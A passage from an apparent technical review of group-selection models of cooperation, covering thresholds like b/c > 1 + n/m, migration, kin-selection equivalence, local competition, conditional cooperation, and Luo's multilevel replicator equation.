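Because z counts migrants over a group's whole lifetime, it depends on how long groups last. At q = 0.001, a group lasts for about 1,000 births on average, so if one offspring in a thousand moves away, z is 1. If splitting becomes half as frequent, groups last twice as long and z doubles. The rare splitting that makes the model solvable therefore also raises z. In a group of ten, 1,000 births amount to about 100 generations. The 5% migration per generation that Levin and Kilmer's altruists could survive would come to 50 migrants per group lifetime, and the required benefit-to-cost ratio would be above 50.

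With few groups, migration does more damage than the added z suggests. Without the simplifications for many large groups, the same calculation gives

b/c > 1 + (n + mz)/(m − 2 − z/n).

With groups of ten, one migrant per group lifetime raises the threshold benefit-to-cost ratio from 2.25 to 3.53 when there are ten groups, from 4.33 to 6.17 when there are five, and from 11 to 15.4 when there are three.

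### Groups of groups

The model extends to more than two levels. Suppose that groups belong to clusters, and that whole clusters occasionally split and replace one another, much more rarely than groups do. A cooperator's descendants must then take over the group, the cluster and finally the population. If there are m₁ groups in each cluster and m₂ clusters, the gains at the two upper levels add up to (m₁ − 1)(b − c) + (m₂ − 1)(b − c), and the condition is

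b/c > 1 + n/(m₁ + m₂ − 3).

Each further level adds its number of units, minus one, to the denominator. If every level has many units, the condition simplifies to b/c > 1 + n/(m₁ + m₂ + …).

Dividing the groups into clusters raises the benefit-to-cost ratio that cooperation requires, because the number of groups per cluster and the number of clusters are added, not multiplied. A hundred groups of ten that all compete with one another require a ratio of 1.10, while the same groups arranged in ten clusters of ten require 1.59. This is still much better for cooperators than a single cluster of ten groups, which requires 2.25, but much of the advantage of having a hundred groups is lost. In one large pool, a cooperative group gains its advantage at 99 successive steps, compared with nine steps inside the cluster and nine between clusters in the clustered population.

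### Frequent splitting and selective extinction

In Traulsen and Nowak's simulations, the results followed the formula closely when q = 0.001. When q = 1, so that every group splits as soon as it exceeds its limit, the required benefit-to-cost ratio was lower, and even two groups could be enough. The rule that two groups never suffice therefore applies only when splitting is rare.

Traulsen, Shoresh and Nowak (2008), in *Analytical Results for Individual and Group Selection of Any Intensity*, give two reasons why frequent splitting helps cooperators. Groups are smaller on average, because many have not grown back to full size since their last split, and mixed groups split too. If a group of eleven with three cooperators divides, all three end up in the same new group about a quarter of the time. They then make up 43% of its members on average, up from 27%. Such chance divisions can give cooperators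 a majority in some groups, even if they don't gain on the faster-breeding defectors at every step. The formula leaves this out, and no equally simple one is known for large q.

Another assumption is that groups die at random. Famine or war might be more likely to destroy groups of defectors. Böttcher and Nagler (2016), in *Promotion of Cooperation by Selective Group Extinction*, kept the rest of the model but made a group's chance of dying inversely proportional to its members' average fitness. A cooperative group then gains b − c twice at every step, once because it splits more often and once because it dies less often. Without migration the condition becomes

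b/c > 1 + n/(2m − 3).

When extinction is selective rather than random, the required benefit-to-cost ratio for groups of ten falls from 2.25 to 1.59 with ten groups and from 11 to 4.33 with three. With two groups, where there was previously no threshold, the required ratio is 11. The effect is largest when there are few groups, because selective extinction protects a lone cooperative group from random elimination, which is much more likely among three groups than among a hundred.

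Böttcher and Nagler checked their formula by simulating populations that began with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors and finding the benefit-to-cost ratio at which both types took over equally often. With q = 0.001 and ω = 0.1, the simulations matched the formula. Migration still hinders cooperation in their formula, with one migrant per group lifetime raising the threshold for ten groups of ten from 1.59 to 2.18. That is slightly below the 2.25 that the original model requires without migration, so how groups die can matter as much as whether individuals migrate between them.

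### What "favoured" means

When the condition holds, selection favours cooperation in the sense that a single cooperator is more likely to take over the population than a neutral mutant. The cooperator's lineage will still probably die out, and in the example with ten groups of ten and b/c = 3, well above the threshold, it does so about 99 times in 100.

Two other definitions of "favoured" give the same threshold in the donation game under weak selection. One requires that a single defector among cooperators be less likely to take over than a neutral mutant, and the other that a single cooperator be more likely to take over a population of defectors than a single defector is to take over a population of cooperators. The second comparison matters most over long periods. If mutations are rare and equally common in both directions, the population switches between all cooperators and all defectors,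 and the two fixation probabilities determine how much time it spends in each state. In the example, the cooperator's chance of taking over is 1.06 times the defector's, so the population is cooperative about 51.5% of the time. Under weak selection, "favoured" may therefore mean only that cooperation is slightly more common than defection over the long run.

The three definitions come apart if the cost of cooperating depends on the partner. For a general game with payoffs R, S, T and P, Traulsen and colleagues give the condition under which cooperators are more likely to take over than defectors:

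2(m − 2)(R − P) + n(R + S − T − P) > 0.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia's Prisoner's Dilemma (R = 11, S = 0, T = 20, P = 5), populations with groups of ten meet the condition if they have at least 14 groups. A single cooperator's chance of taking over the population exceeds the neutral value with 13 or more groups, but a single defector's chance also exceeds it with up to 14. Selection therefore helps whichever type is rare when there are 13 or 14 groups. All three tests favour cooperators only when there are 15 or more.

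If the number of groups is much larger than the group size, the first term dominates and the condition reduces to R > P, which holds in every Prisoner's Dilemma. If the group size is much larger than the number of groups, the second term dominates, and it is negative in every Prisoner's Dilemma because T > R and P > S.

### Stronger selection

Weak selection excludes many of the cases that made altruism a puzzle. If a vervet's alarm call gets it caught by a predator, it loses much more than a hundredth of its expected offspring. Raising ω in the original model is not enough to cover such cases, because fitness there is a linear function of payoff, so a cooperator surrounded by defectors could have a negative number of offspring.

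Traulsen and colleagues solved this problem in 2008 by making fitness an exponential function of payoff, e^(ω × payoff), which is always positive. (They write β for ω.) For small ω this is nearly the same as the linear version. For any ω, it lets them calculate the ratio of the two fixation probabilities exactly. In the donation game, the cooperator's chance divided by the defector's is

e^(ω[(m − 2)(b − c) − nc]).

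This ratio is above 1 exactly when b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2). The threshold that Traulsen and Nowak found for weak selection therefore holds at any intensity, provided that cooperation counts as "favoured" when cooperators are more likely to take over than defectors. The intensity of selection affects only how far the ratio is from 1. In ten groups of ten with b = 3 and c = 1, the ratio is 1.06 at ω = 0.01, 1.8 at ω = 0.1 and about 400 at ω = 1.

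Under strong selection, comparison with a neutral mutant no longer shows which type selection favors. At ω = 1, a single cooperator takes over about four times in a million attempts and a single defector about once in a hundred million, while a neutral mutant would succeed once in a hundred. Both types do worse than a neutral mutant because cooperators almost never take over a group of defectors, and a group of defectors almost never takes over a population of cooperative groups. The comparison therefore implies that selection opposes both types, although cooperators are about 400 times as likely to succeed.

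Under strong selection, the starting point therefore matters. A population of defectors would need, on average, about 250,000 cooperative mutants before one took over, even though b/c is above the threshold. If mutations are rare, this may take longer than the population lasts, and the long-run comparison then has little bearing on what an observer would see.

The 2008 result depends on the exponential function. Traulsen and colleagues defend it by arguing that the choice of function usually affects the speed of evolution but not its direction, and they note that researchers seldom justify the linear function either. Their calculation still requires that groups split rarely. It also excludes games in which cooperators and defectors can coexist within a group, because one type may then take so long to replace the other that groups would still be mixed when they split.

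## 2007 to 2026: how the condition changes with the life cycle and the form of competition

Traulsen and Nowak treated group selection and kin selection as different mechanisms. They doubted that kin selection theory could reproduce their condition, because its usual methods identify stable states and do little to account for chance in a finite population. Within a year, Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007), in *Group selection and kin selection*, derived the same inequality from kin selection, including the exact version for few groups and for migration. They then changed the life cycle to see how much of the result still held, and later work has varied other assumptions of the 2006 model.

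### The same inequality from kin selection

In this theory, relatedness is a comparison with the whole population. Let Q be the probability that two individuals carry copies of a gene from the same ancestor. The relatedness of group members is then

R = (Q in the group − Q in the population) / (1 − Q in the population).

If Q is 0.95 within groups and 0.50 in the population at large, R is 0.9. If Q in the population rises to 0.90, R falls to 0.5, even though group members are as alike as before. The comparison with the population matters because helping spreads a gene only if the recipients are more likely than their competitors to carry it.

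Relatedness therefore falls when there are few groups, because the drift among groups that Leigh described soon leaves them all descended from one ancestral group. Outsiders then closely resemble group members.

In the 2006 model itself, every group is uniform by the time groups compete, so relatedness is always 1 and the number of groups matters only through the number of steps to a takeover. To connect the result with more typical kin selection models, Lehmann and colleagues built a second model with a different life cycle:

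1. All adults produce many young and then die. Cooperators have fewer young themselves but raise the output of their neighbours.
2. The young of each group form new groups of n members, and more productive groups form more of them.
3. The new groups compete at random for the m available places.
4. Each surviving individual moves to another group with probability d.

With many groups and little migration, the relatedness of two members drawn at random from a group (possibly the same one twice) is about

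R = 1 − (n − 1)(1/m + 2d).

For 100 groups of ten without migration, R is 0.91. Halving the number of groups lowers it to 0.82, and so does letting 0.5% of individuals migrate. Cooperation spreads if

b/c > 1 + n/m + 2nd.

This is the 2006 condition with 2*nd* in place of *z*. Lehmann and colleagues call 2*nd* the effective number of migrants. The factor of 2 appears because two group members lose their shared ancestry if either lineage came from elsewhere.

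Cooperation can withstand much more migration under some life cycles than under others. In groups of ten with 5% migration per generation, 2nd = 1, so the threshold is 2 + n/m. The same migration rate pushed the threshold above 50 in the 2006 model with q = 0.001, where groups split far less often.

Lehmann and colleagues argue that the condition also covers other genetic and mating systems, and populations in which groups go extinct and others recolonize their sites, because these differences change only the effective number of migrants. But the condition holds only if whole groups compete with groups from anywhere in the population. If individuals instead compete for places near their birthplace, relatives take places from one another. In the simplest model of this kind, where generations do not overlap and everyone disperses with the same fixed probability, this competition exactly cancels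 the advantage of living among relatives, so no benefit-to-cost ratio is high enough to favor cooperation.

Kanwal and Gardner (2022), in *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal*, found that this cancellation does not hold if individuals can respond to crowding. Selection favours leaving crowded places more readily, so more young leave altruistic neighbourhoods and relatives compete less with each other.

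### Which part of the dispute affects the threshold

Lehmann and colleagues concluded that the mechanism in the 2006 model "is kin selection" and that a separate name would only cause confusion. Both derivations give the same threshold for that model at every group size, number of groups and migration rate, so the choice of name does not affect it.

Van Veelen, Luo and Simon (2014), in *A simple model of group selection*, tested the wider claim that kin selection theory can handle every model of group selection, using a set of models related to Luo's with very many groups and very many members in each. They found that Hamilton's rule predicts the direction of selection correctly only if relatedness is redefined whenever the model's parameters change. They also derived the population's path over time from a partial differential equation, and showed that this path cannot be derived using inclusive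 fitness, the accounting method behind Hamilton's rule.

The problem with relatedness affects thresholds, because a definition of relatedness fixed in advance gives the wrong threshold for some parameter values. Choosing the right definition for each value requires already knowing the correct threshold. The problem with the path over time affects forecasts of how a population reaches its final state, but thresholds do not depend on those forecasts.

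Much of the remaining disagreement comes from using "kin selection" for both a process and a prediction. In *The group selection-inclusive fitness equivalence claim*, van Veelen (2020) defines kin selection as the process in which individuals who share genes by descent interact more often than they would by chance. Hamilton's rule is a prediction about the direction of selection. It can fail among relatives if the effect of one cooperator depends on how many others there are. If the effects add up, it can hold even among non-relatives who choose like-minded partners. Effects do add up in the donation game, so the dispute over the 2006 model is only about naming. The dispute becomes substantive in games where cooperation is beneficial only if enough others cooperate.

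### When groups compete with their neighbours

In the models so far, a group that splits can displace any other group, but real groups more often displace the ones next to them. *The cancellation effect at the group level* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2020) gives the example of the Shilluk, whose settlements lie in a line along the west bank of the Nile and feud mostly with their direct neighbours.

Their model places m groups of n individuals on a ring. At each step, one of three things happens: an individual replaces a member of its own group, a group replaces a group with a copy of itself, or two individuals from neighbouring groups trade places. Cooperators reproduce less often than defectors in their group, in proportion to c. Groups with more cooperators reproduce more often, in proportion to b. Because b here is an advantage to the group as a whole, thresholds can be below 1 and are not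 directly comparable with those of the 2006 model.

Akdeniz and van Veelen compared a version in which the new group replaces a neighbour with one in which every group is equally likely to die. (In both, the new group occasionally replaces its own parent.) Let r₀ be relatedness within a group and r₁ relatedness between members of neighbouring groups. If individuals are as likely to die through individual replacement as through group replacement, the conditions under weak selection are

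- global competition: b/c > (1 − r₀)/r₀
- local competition: b/c > (1 − r₀)/(r₀ − r₁) × m/(m − 1).

The term r₁ is the cancellation effect. Because groups and migrants spread to neighbouring positions, cooperative groups tend to have cooperative neighbours. A cooperative group that reproduces is therefore likely to replace another cooperative group, which does little to spread cooperation.

For 50 groups of ten, solving the model for both kinds of competition gives these thresholds:

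| Share of events that are migrations | b/c must exceed, global competition | b/c must exceed, local competition |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 10% | 0.48 | 1.98 |
| 50% | 1.71 | 6.41 |

When 10% of events are migrations, local competition roughly quadruples the threshold. Members of a group are more closely related under local competition (0.81 against 0.68), which by itself would help cooperators. But relatedness between members of neighbouring groups is 0.71, so cooperators lose most of that advantage.

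The gap disappears when migration is extremely rare, because every group then consists entirely of cooperators or entirely of defectors. Replacing a group with another of the same type changes nothing, so only contests between unlike groups matter. Local competition changes how often these contests occur but not the odds of either side winning. The gap also disappears when migration is frequent enough to mix the whole population between reproductions, and there is no gap with two or three groups.

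The 2006 threshold without migration should therefore be fairly safe from this objection, since it also assumes uniform groups, but the thresholds with migration are less safe. The effect also matters for field studies that infer the required benefit from F_ST alone. These studies implicitly assume global competition, so they make conditions look too favourable for cooperation if groups mainly fight their neighbours.

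Few populations live in a ring of groups, which is the simplest possible arrangement. Akdeniz and van Veelen expect the effect in more realistic landscapes too, but its size would depend on how many neighbours each group has and how far migrants travel.

### Mutation in place of migration

For groups that exchange no migrants but acquire defectors by mutation, Takeuchi and colleagues found that the largest group size that sustains altruism follows a power law,

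n ∝ u^(−α),

where u is the mutation rate (they write m for it). If α is 1, doubling the mutation rate halves that size. If α is 1/3, it takes an eightfold increase to do the same, and if α is 0, the mutation rate has no effect.

The exponent depends on how mutation changes the variance within and between groups. As in the Price equation, altruism neither rises nor falls when the variance multiplied by the strength of selection is equal at the two levels. The ratio of the variances must therefore stay constant along the boundary between the conditions where altruism rises and those where it falls.

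When a trait varies by degrees, such as how much of a chemical a cell releases, a mutation is equally likely to raise or lower it. Mutations increase the variance within groups and, as groups drift apart, the variance between them. Under very weak selection, both variances are proportional to u, so u cancels out of their ratio and α is close to 0. Under somewhat stronger selection, the variance between groups grows more slowly with u, as u^(2/3), while the variance within groups still grows as nu, so n must shrink as u^(−1/3) to keep the ratio constant.

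An all-or-nothing trait behaves differently because every mutation in a group of altruists produces a defector, and every mutation in a group of defectors produces an altruist. Mutation therefore pushes all groups towards the same even mix, which turns variance between groups into variance within them. The ratio of within-group to between-group variance is then roughly proportional to nu, so α is close to 1 under weak selection, as it is for migration in Kimura's index.

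Stronger selection raises α for traits that vary by degrees and lowers it for all-or-nothing traits, bringing the two values closer together. When selection is very strong, the theory for traits that vary by degrees no longer holds. In simulations with selection this strong, groups alternated between growth and decline. A group shrank to a few members as defectors accumulated, and if those few happened to be unusually altruistic, it grew again. Such recoveries were extremely rare, but all the groups alive at the end descended from groups that had recovered in this way.

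These results describe evolution over short periods, because the model lets altruism increase or decrease without limit. But they show that a threshold derived for a single gene with two variants may greatly overstate how much mutation harms a trait influenced by many genes.

### Large groups in which cooperation is conditional

The donation game assumes that cooperators keep giving up c even when almost nobody else cooperates. *Altruism Can Proliferate through Population Viscosity despite High Random Gene Flow* (Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha, 2013) dropped this assumption and found that cooperation could spread in large groups that receive many migrants.

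In each generation of the two-level Fisher-Wright framework, every new group descends from one old group, and more productive groups are more likely to be chosen. Each member of the new group then descends from a member of the chosen group, and fitter individuals are more likely to be parents. Finally, a fraction d of all individuals moves to random groups. The life cycle is nearly the same as in the second model of Lehmann and colleagues, but the framework allows any payoffs and any strength of selection. *Two-level Fisher-Wright framework with selection and migration* (2018) points out that the framework becomes Wilson's trait-group model if everyone migrates in every generation.

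The members of a group play T rounds of a game in which cooperating lowers a member's own payoff by c and gives the others a shared benefit b. Defectors never cooperate. Cooperators cooperate in the first round and then continue only if at least a share c/b of the group cooperated in the previous round. Below that share, they would lose more by cooperating than they get back. These cooperators are still altruists in the strong sense, since each would have more offspring as a defector.

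With a single round, cooperators can invade only if R > c/b, which is Hamilton's rule. More rounds lower the required relatedness. For large groups and weak selection with b = 3c, the condition that Schonmann and colleagues derived gives these values:

| Average number of rounds | Relatedness must exceed | Migrants per group per generation must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 2.3 |
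| 100 | 0.11 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 6.4 |

If b is five times c, cooperators can withstand about 12 migrants per generation with 1,000 rounds. Group size does not appear separately in the condition, because in large groups only the number of migrants matters. The required relatedness falls roughly in proportion to 1/ln T, where T is the number of rounds, so each tenfold increase in T lowers it by less than the one before.

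Conditional cooperators lose in only one round in an unfavourable group but gain in every round in a favourable one. They can therefore spread even if favourable groups are uncommon, as long as those groups are not too rare. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson had concluded in 1988 that this strategy would fail in large groups. They assumed in effect that each group member is independently related to a given cooperator. Under this assumption, at a relatedness of 0.1, the chance that a third of a group of 100 are relatives of the cooperator is less than one in a billion.

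Schonmann and colleagues showed that relatives cluster much more than this. Once a lineage happens to become common in a group, most of its members' offspring also grow up among relatives. At a relatedness of 0.1, about 2.6% of rare cooperators would be in groups where at least a third of the members share their gene by descent. These groups are common enough to outweigh the many where cooperation fails after one round.

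Here the dispute about Hamilton's rule affects the threshold. A standard kin selection method, which uses only average relatedness and the slope of the fitness function, would give a relatedness threshold of 0.33 regardless of the number of rounds. The correct threshold with 1,000 rounds is less than a quarter of that.

The model has an unlimited number of groups, so the result does not cover populations with only a few. It also assumes that cooperators notice at once when too few others are cooperating. If they stop only after several failed rounds, the relevant T is the number of rounds divided by the number of failures they tolerate. A thousand rounds with ten failures is then equivalent to a hundred rounds with one.

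### Reciprocity between pairs

Murase, Hilbe and Baek (2022), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations*, studied conditional cooperation between pairs. In their model, each player plays an endlessly repeated donation game with every other member of the group and responds to the previous round. There are 16 deterministic strategies of this kind, and players occasionally make mistakes. Players usually imitate successful members of their own group but sometimes imitate someone from another group.

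No group ever replaces another in this model, which changes the role of m. For simple cooperators and defectors who play only once, the condition for cooperators to be more likely to take over than defectors becomes

(1 − 1/m)(b − c) > nc + (b − c),

if payoffs influence imitation equally strongly within and between groups. The 2006 model has the same right-hand side, but its left-hand side is (m − 1)(b − c), which is m times as large. There, cooperators have to overcome defectors inside one group, whose copies then replace the other groups whole. When people imitate individuals, cooperators have to overcome defectors again inside every group. The inequality can never hold, so unconditional cooperation is not favoured with any number of groups.

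Reciprocal strategies can do better because they do not always lose to defectors. Murase and colleagues kept the population at 120 and compared 60 groups of two with a single group of 120. With c = 1, the effect of dividing the population depended on b:

- At b = 1.5, the small groups cooperated more.
- At b = 3, the single large group cooperated much more.
- At b = 6, cooperation was nearly complete in both.

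At b = 1.5, the difference comes from tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. When paired with a constant defector, it earns as much as the defector and so has an even chance of replacing it. Pairs of tit-for-tat players then earn more than pairs of defectors, and people in other groups imitate them. A single tit-for-tat player replaces a population of defectors about half the time, compared with 18% in the undivided population.

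At b = 3, the large group settles on a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats a move that worked and changes one that did not. No other strategy in the set can readily displace it there. But in a group of two, a player can get ahead by harming its only rival more than itself. A strategy that cooperates only after both players have defected beats win-stay, lose-shift in this way, and can then be replaced by constant defectors.

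Larger groups can therefore make cooperation easier when cooperators can respond to defection. The rule b/c > 1 + n/m, by which larger groups make cooperation harder, assumes that they cannot. If they can, a larger group also reduces what a player gains by harming a rival.

### When cooperative groups lose to their neighbours

All the models so far give cooperative groups an advantage over others. A group that cooperates with its neighbours may instead bear a cost that they do not. Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models*, simulated this case with 1,000 groups of about 100 individuals on a ring. Individuals play a Prisoner's Dilemma within their group, and each group plays a second Prisoner's Dilemma with its two neighbours. The average cooperation of a group's members determines both the benefit it gives its neighbours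 and the cost it bears.

Cooperation is then at a disadvantage at both levels, and disappears if groups interact at random. On the ring it can survive, depending on how groups replace one another. If a group with a high payoff splits and replaces a random neighbour, the cancellation effect again makes cooperation disappear, even without any selection inside groups. Cooperation can persist if the group replaces its worst-performing neighbour instead, or if a group dies and its best-performing neighbour takes over the site.

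Choosing the worst or best neighbour matters because cooperative groups have high payoffs inside a cooperative cluster and low payoffs when defectors surround them. Selection between neighbours lets cooperative clusters expand, whereas random replacement mostly exchanges one cooperative group for another.

Cooperation did not require selection across the whole ring. When the first step was to remove a group, cooperation was highest if that group was chosen at random. When the first step was to split a group, moderate selection for high payoffs increased cooperation in some cases, particularly if selection inside groups was relatively strong, but always splitting the group with the highest payoff did not. Cooperation also rose when groups split more unevenly, because this made the groups differ more.

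The same pattern held on a square grid of 2,500 groups, where average cooperation settled at 0.59 or 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the strength of selection inside groups. *The rules of multiplayer cooperation in networks of communities* reports a somewhat similar result. With many communities, the threshold for cooperation rises with community size under all six replacement rules studied, but two of the rules cut it to less than half.

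Local competition hinders cooperation in Akdeniz and van Veelen's model but helps it in Ispolatov and colleagues' 2026 model. The results are compatible because the models make different assumptions about how cooperation benefits groups. In the earlier model, cooperation makes a group more productive wherever it is, so cooperative neighbours are only tougher competitors. In the 2026 model, a group's success depends on what its neighbours give it, so cooperative groups need cooperative neighbours.

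### Assumptions that raise or lower the threshold

The benefit-to-cost ratio that cooperation requires depends on more than group size, the number of groups and the migration rate. The table sorts the other assumptions by their effect on this ratio when everything else is unchanged.

| Assumption | Effect on the required b/c | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Groups compete more often | Lowers it | Fewer migrants arrive between one round of competition and the next |
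| Cooperators stop when too few others join in | Lowers it | They lose little in bad groups and gain repeatedly in good ones |
| Groups help their neighbours, and selection acts between neighbours | Lowers it | Clusters of cooperative groups can expand |
| Groups compete mainly with neighbours, with moderate migration | Raises it, about fourfold in one example | Cooperative groups displace one another |
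| Individuals compete for places near home | Raises it, in the simplest case beyond any limit | Relatives displace one another |
| People copy individuals, and groups never replace groups | Raises it, beyond any limit for unconditional cooperation | Cooperators must win inside every group |
| Mutation of an all-or-nothing trait | Raises it | Groups become more alike |
| Larger groups of reciprocators | Raises or lowers it, depending on the benefit | Tit-for-tat spreads less easily, but harming a rival pays less |

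## 2014 to 2022: models with infinitely many large groups

Most of the thresholds so far come from comparing the chances that cooperators or defectors take over the whole population. That comparison works best for small groups, which soon become all cooperators or all defectors. The 2006 model requires every group to become uniform in this way before it splits, but in a group of a thousand, a neutral mutant that takes over needs about a million births. Large groups are therefore usually still mixed when they compete, and their chances of success depend on their mix of cooperators and defectors.

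In some games one type never replaces the other. Cooney (2018) points out in *The Replicator Dynamics for Multilevel Selection in Evolutionary Games* that selection at either level can favour a mixture of cooperators and defectors. When it does, a fixation probability gives little information about the long-run state of the population. Researchers therefore began to follow the whole distribution of groups, tracking, for example, how the fractions of groups with 10% or 50% cooperators change over time.

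### Luo's model

Shishi Luo introduced the model behind most of this work in 2014. It has m groups of n individuals, and two processes run at the same time:

- **Individuals reproduce.** Cooperators do so at rate 1 and defectors at the higher rate 1 + s. Each offspring replaces a random member of its own group.
- **Groups reproduce.** A group with a share x of cooperators produces an exact copy of itself at rate w(1 + rx), and the copy replaces a random group.

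Here s and r are the strengths of selection among individuals and among groups, and w is the rate of group events relative to individual ones. *Scaling limits of a model for selection at two scales* (Luo and Mattingly, 2017) illustrates the process with three groups of three that contain 3, 0 and 2 cooperators. A defector in the mixed group reproduces and replaces a cooperator, which lowers the total number of cooperators from five to four. Then the all-cooperator group copies itself and replaces the all-defector group, which raises the total to seven.

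Their main example is a virus, which resembles Leigh's parasites. The defector is a strain that multiplies quickly but may make its host too ill to infect anyone else.

Luo's groups pass on their composition unchanged, unlike groups in the 2006 model, which split at random. They exchange no migrants, and each has a single parent group. Luo's model therefore meets the first two of Leigh's three conditions by construction. It has no mutation, so an all-cooperator group stays that way until another group replaces it.

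### The limiting equation

Luo simplified the model by letting the number of groups, m, grow without limit. Each event changes the fraction of groups with a given composition by 1/m, and events occur at a rate proportional to m, so the variance of the change is proportional to m × 1/m², or 1/m. This variance approaches zero as m grows, so in the limit chance no longer affects the fraction of groups with each composition. *Exploring the Evolution of Altruistic Punishment with a PDE Model* (2024) reaches the same result for groups that compete in pairs.

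Luo then let group size grow without limit as well. Drift inside groups contributes a term proportional to 1/n, which also vanishes. Luo and Mattingly later proved that the random process does converge to the resulting equation. In a form that also covers later versions of the model, it reads:

∂φ/∂t = ∂[x(1 − x)π(x)φ]/∂x + λ[G(x) − Ḡ]φ.

φ(x) is the distribution of groups by their share x of cooperators, as in Kimura's equation, which kept the drift term. The function π(x) is the advantage of a defector over a cooperator in a group with that share. G(x) is the part of a group's replication rate that depends on its composition, and Ḡ is the average of G over all groups. The notation follows *Long-Time Behavior of a PDE Replicator Equation for Multilevel Selection* (Cooney and Mori, 2022), except that the paper uses u instead of φ. In Luo's model, π(x) = 1 and G(x) = x.

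The term with π describes selection within groups, which moves every mixed group towards all defection at speed x(1 − x)π(x). When π is 1, the ratio of cooperators to defectors in a group falls by a factor of e, about 2.7, per unit of time. If a π of 1 means that defectors reproduce 1% faster, one unit is about 100 generations. The share of cooperators in a group takes 2.2 units to fall from 90% to 50%, and 4.6 units to fall from 99% to 50%. The decline is slow near full cooperation because there are few defectors to reproduce.

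The term with λ describes selection between groups and works like the last term of Kimura's equation. It makes groups with an above-average G more common without changing any group's composition.

The relative strength of between-group competition is

λ = Λw_G/w_I.

Λ is the rate at which groups copy themselves relative to the rate at which individuals reproduce. The selection strengths w_G and w_I determine how much payoffs affect group and individual reproduction, respectively. In Luo's original symbols, λ = wr/s.

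Suppose a group copies itself once in the time its members each reproduce 100 times on average. Then Λ is 0.01. If selection is equally strong at both levels, λ is also 0.01. For λ to reach 1, selection between groups must be 100 times as strong as selection within them. Luo and Mattingly make the general point that both levels affect the outcome only if their forces are comparable, and that stronger selection between groups must offset slow group reproduction.

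### The supply of nearly all-cooperator groups

The long-run outcome depends on λ and on how many groups start out very close to full cooperation. The Hölder exponent, θ, measures how rare these groups are. It is the number for which the fraction of groups with a defector share of at most ε shrinks in proportion to ε^θ as ε approaches zero.

The simplest example is the uniform distribution, in which every composition is equally common. One group in ten has at least 90% cooperators, and one in a hundred has at least 99%. The fraction of groups shrinks in proportion to the permitted share of defectors, so θ = 1. The table compares the uniform distribution with two others from a family that Cooney uses.

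| θ | Groups with at least 90% cooperators | At least 99% | At least 99.9% | Average share of cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | 10% | 3.2% | 67% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 33% |

θ does not depend on the average share of cooperators, although the average falls as θ rises in this table. If 99% of groups consist entirely of defectors and the other 1% are spread uniformly between 0% and 100% cooperators, the average is 0.5%, but θ is 1. If every group starts with between 80% and 90% cooperators, no group is close to all cooperators, so θ is infinite. If a positive fraction of groups start with no defectors, θ is 0.

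### Luo and Mattingly's threshold

In Luo's model, a group that still has many cooperators after a long time must have started with almost no defectors. A group that starts with 99.9% cooperators takes 6.9 units of time to fall to 50%, and one that starts with 99.99% takes 9.2. Each tenfold reduction in the initial share of defectors delays the fall by another 2.3 units.

During those 2.3 units, a nearly all-cooperator group multiplies about 10^λ times as much as an all-defector group. But groups that start with a tenth as many defectors are rarer by a factor of 10^θ. If λ is greater than θ, their extra growth more than makes up for their rarity, and the descendants of ever rarer groups sustain cooperation. If λ is smaller than θ, their extra growth doesn't make up for their rarity, and defectors take over.

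Luo and Mattingly proved that this comparison determines the outcome:

- If λ > θ, the population settles into a stable distribution in which cooperators and defectors coexist.
- If λ ≤ θ, almost all groups approach complete defection.

In the stable distribution, the average share of cooperators is 1 − θ/λ. For a population that starts uniform, this share is 20% at λ = 1.25, 50% at λ = 2 and 75% at λ = 4. At λ = 2 the uniform distribution does not change, because the copying of cooperative groups exactly offsets the decline of cooperation inside groups.

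At one extreme of θ, if any positive fraction of groups start with no defectors, cooperators take over the whole population for any λ above zero. At the other extreme, if no group starts with more than 90% cooperators, defectors take over however large λ is. Average cooperation may still rise for a while then, but every group is moving toward full defection and nothing replaces the most cooperative ones.

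The equation also leaves θ unchanged at every finite time, so the initial distribution has a permanent effect, and the model does not explain where that distribution comes from. A uniform distribution assumes much more variation among large groups than random formation would produce. If groups of a thousand form at random from a population that is half cooperators, their shares of cooperators have a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points. A group with 90% cooperators would be 25 standard deviations above the average. As group size increases, the shares in randomly formed groups all approach the population average, so θ becomes infinite and cooperation cannot last.

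Having very few founders has the opposite effect. If two random individuals found each group and half the population cooperates, a quarter of the groups start with only cooperators. Then θ is 0, and cooperators win at any positive λ. Like Wilson's haystack result, this one depends on groups with only cooperators, and mutation or migration would soon introduce defectors into them.

### Payoffs from games

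A defector's advantage in Luo's model is the same in every group. Cooney replaced it with payoffs from a game and made a group's replication rate depend on its members' average payoff. In the donation game, π(x) is always c, and G rises from 0 in an all-defector group to b − c in an all-cooperator group. Cooperation persists if λ(b − c) > θc, or

b/c > 1 + θ/λ.

The condition b/c > 1 + θ/λ has the same form as the 2006 rule, b/c > 1 + n/m. If the initial distribution is uniform (θ = 1), the benefit must exceed twice the cost when λ = 1 and 11 times the cost when λ = 0.1.

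In other games the advantage of defecting depends on how many others cooperate. A defector gains P − S over a cooperator when everyone else defects, and T − R when everyone else cooperates. Cooney could at first prove the long-run outcome only for games in which the change within groups has an exact solution. Cooney (2019), in *Analysis of Multilevel Replicator Dynamics for General Two-Strategy Social Dilemmas*, then found the threshold for every Prisoner's Dilemma:

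λ* = θ(T − R)/(R − P).

Consider the Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 2.5, S = 1, T = 4.5 and P = 2. A defector in a nearly all-cooperator group gains T − R = 2 over a cooperator, while the average payoff in an all-cooperator group is only R − P = 0.5 higher than in an all-defector group. The threshold is therefore

λ* = θ × 2/0.5 = 4θ.

A population that starts out uniform needs λ above 4. With θ = 3, which Cooney and Mori use to illustrate a game with these payoffs, it needs λ above 12. The Stanford Encyclopedia's game (R = 11, S = 0, T = 20, P = 5) has a lower threshold of 1.5θ. In that game, the individual gain from defecting is larger (9), but so is the group's gain from cooperating (6).

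The cost of cooperating among defectors, P − S, does not appear in the threshold, although it mattered in the 2006 model, where a single cooperator had to take over a group of defectors. In the limiting equation, no mixed group becomes more cooperative. Cooperation survives through groups that start near full cooperation and decline slowly, so only the temptation to defect in such groups matters.

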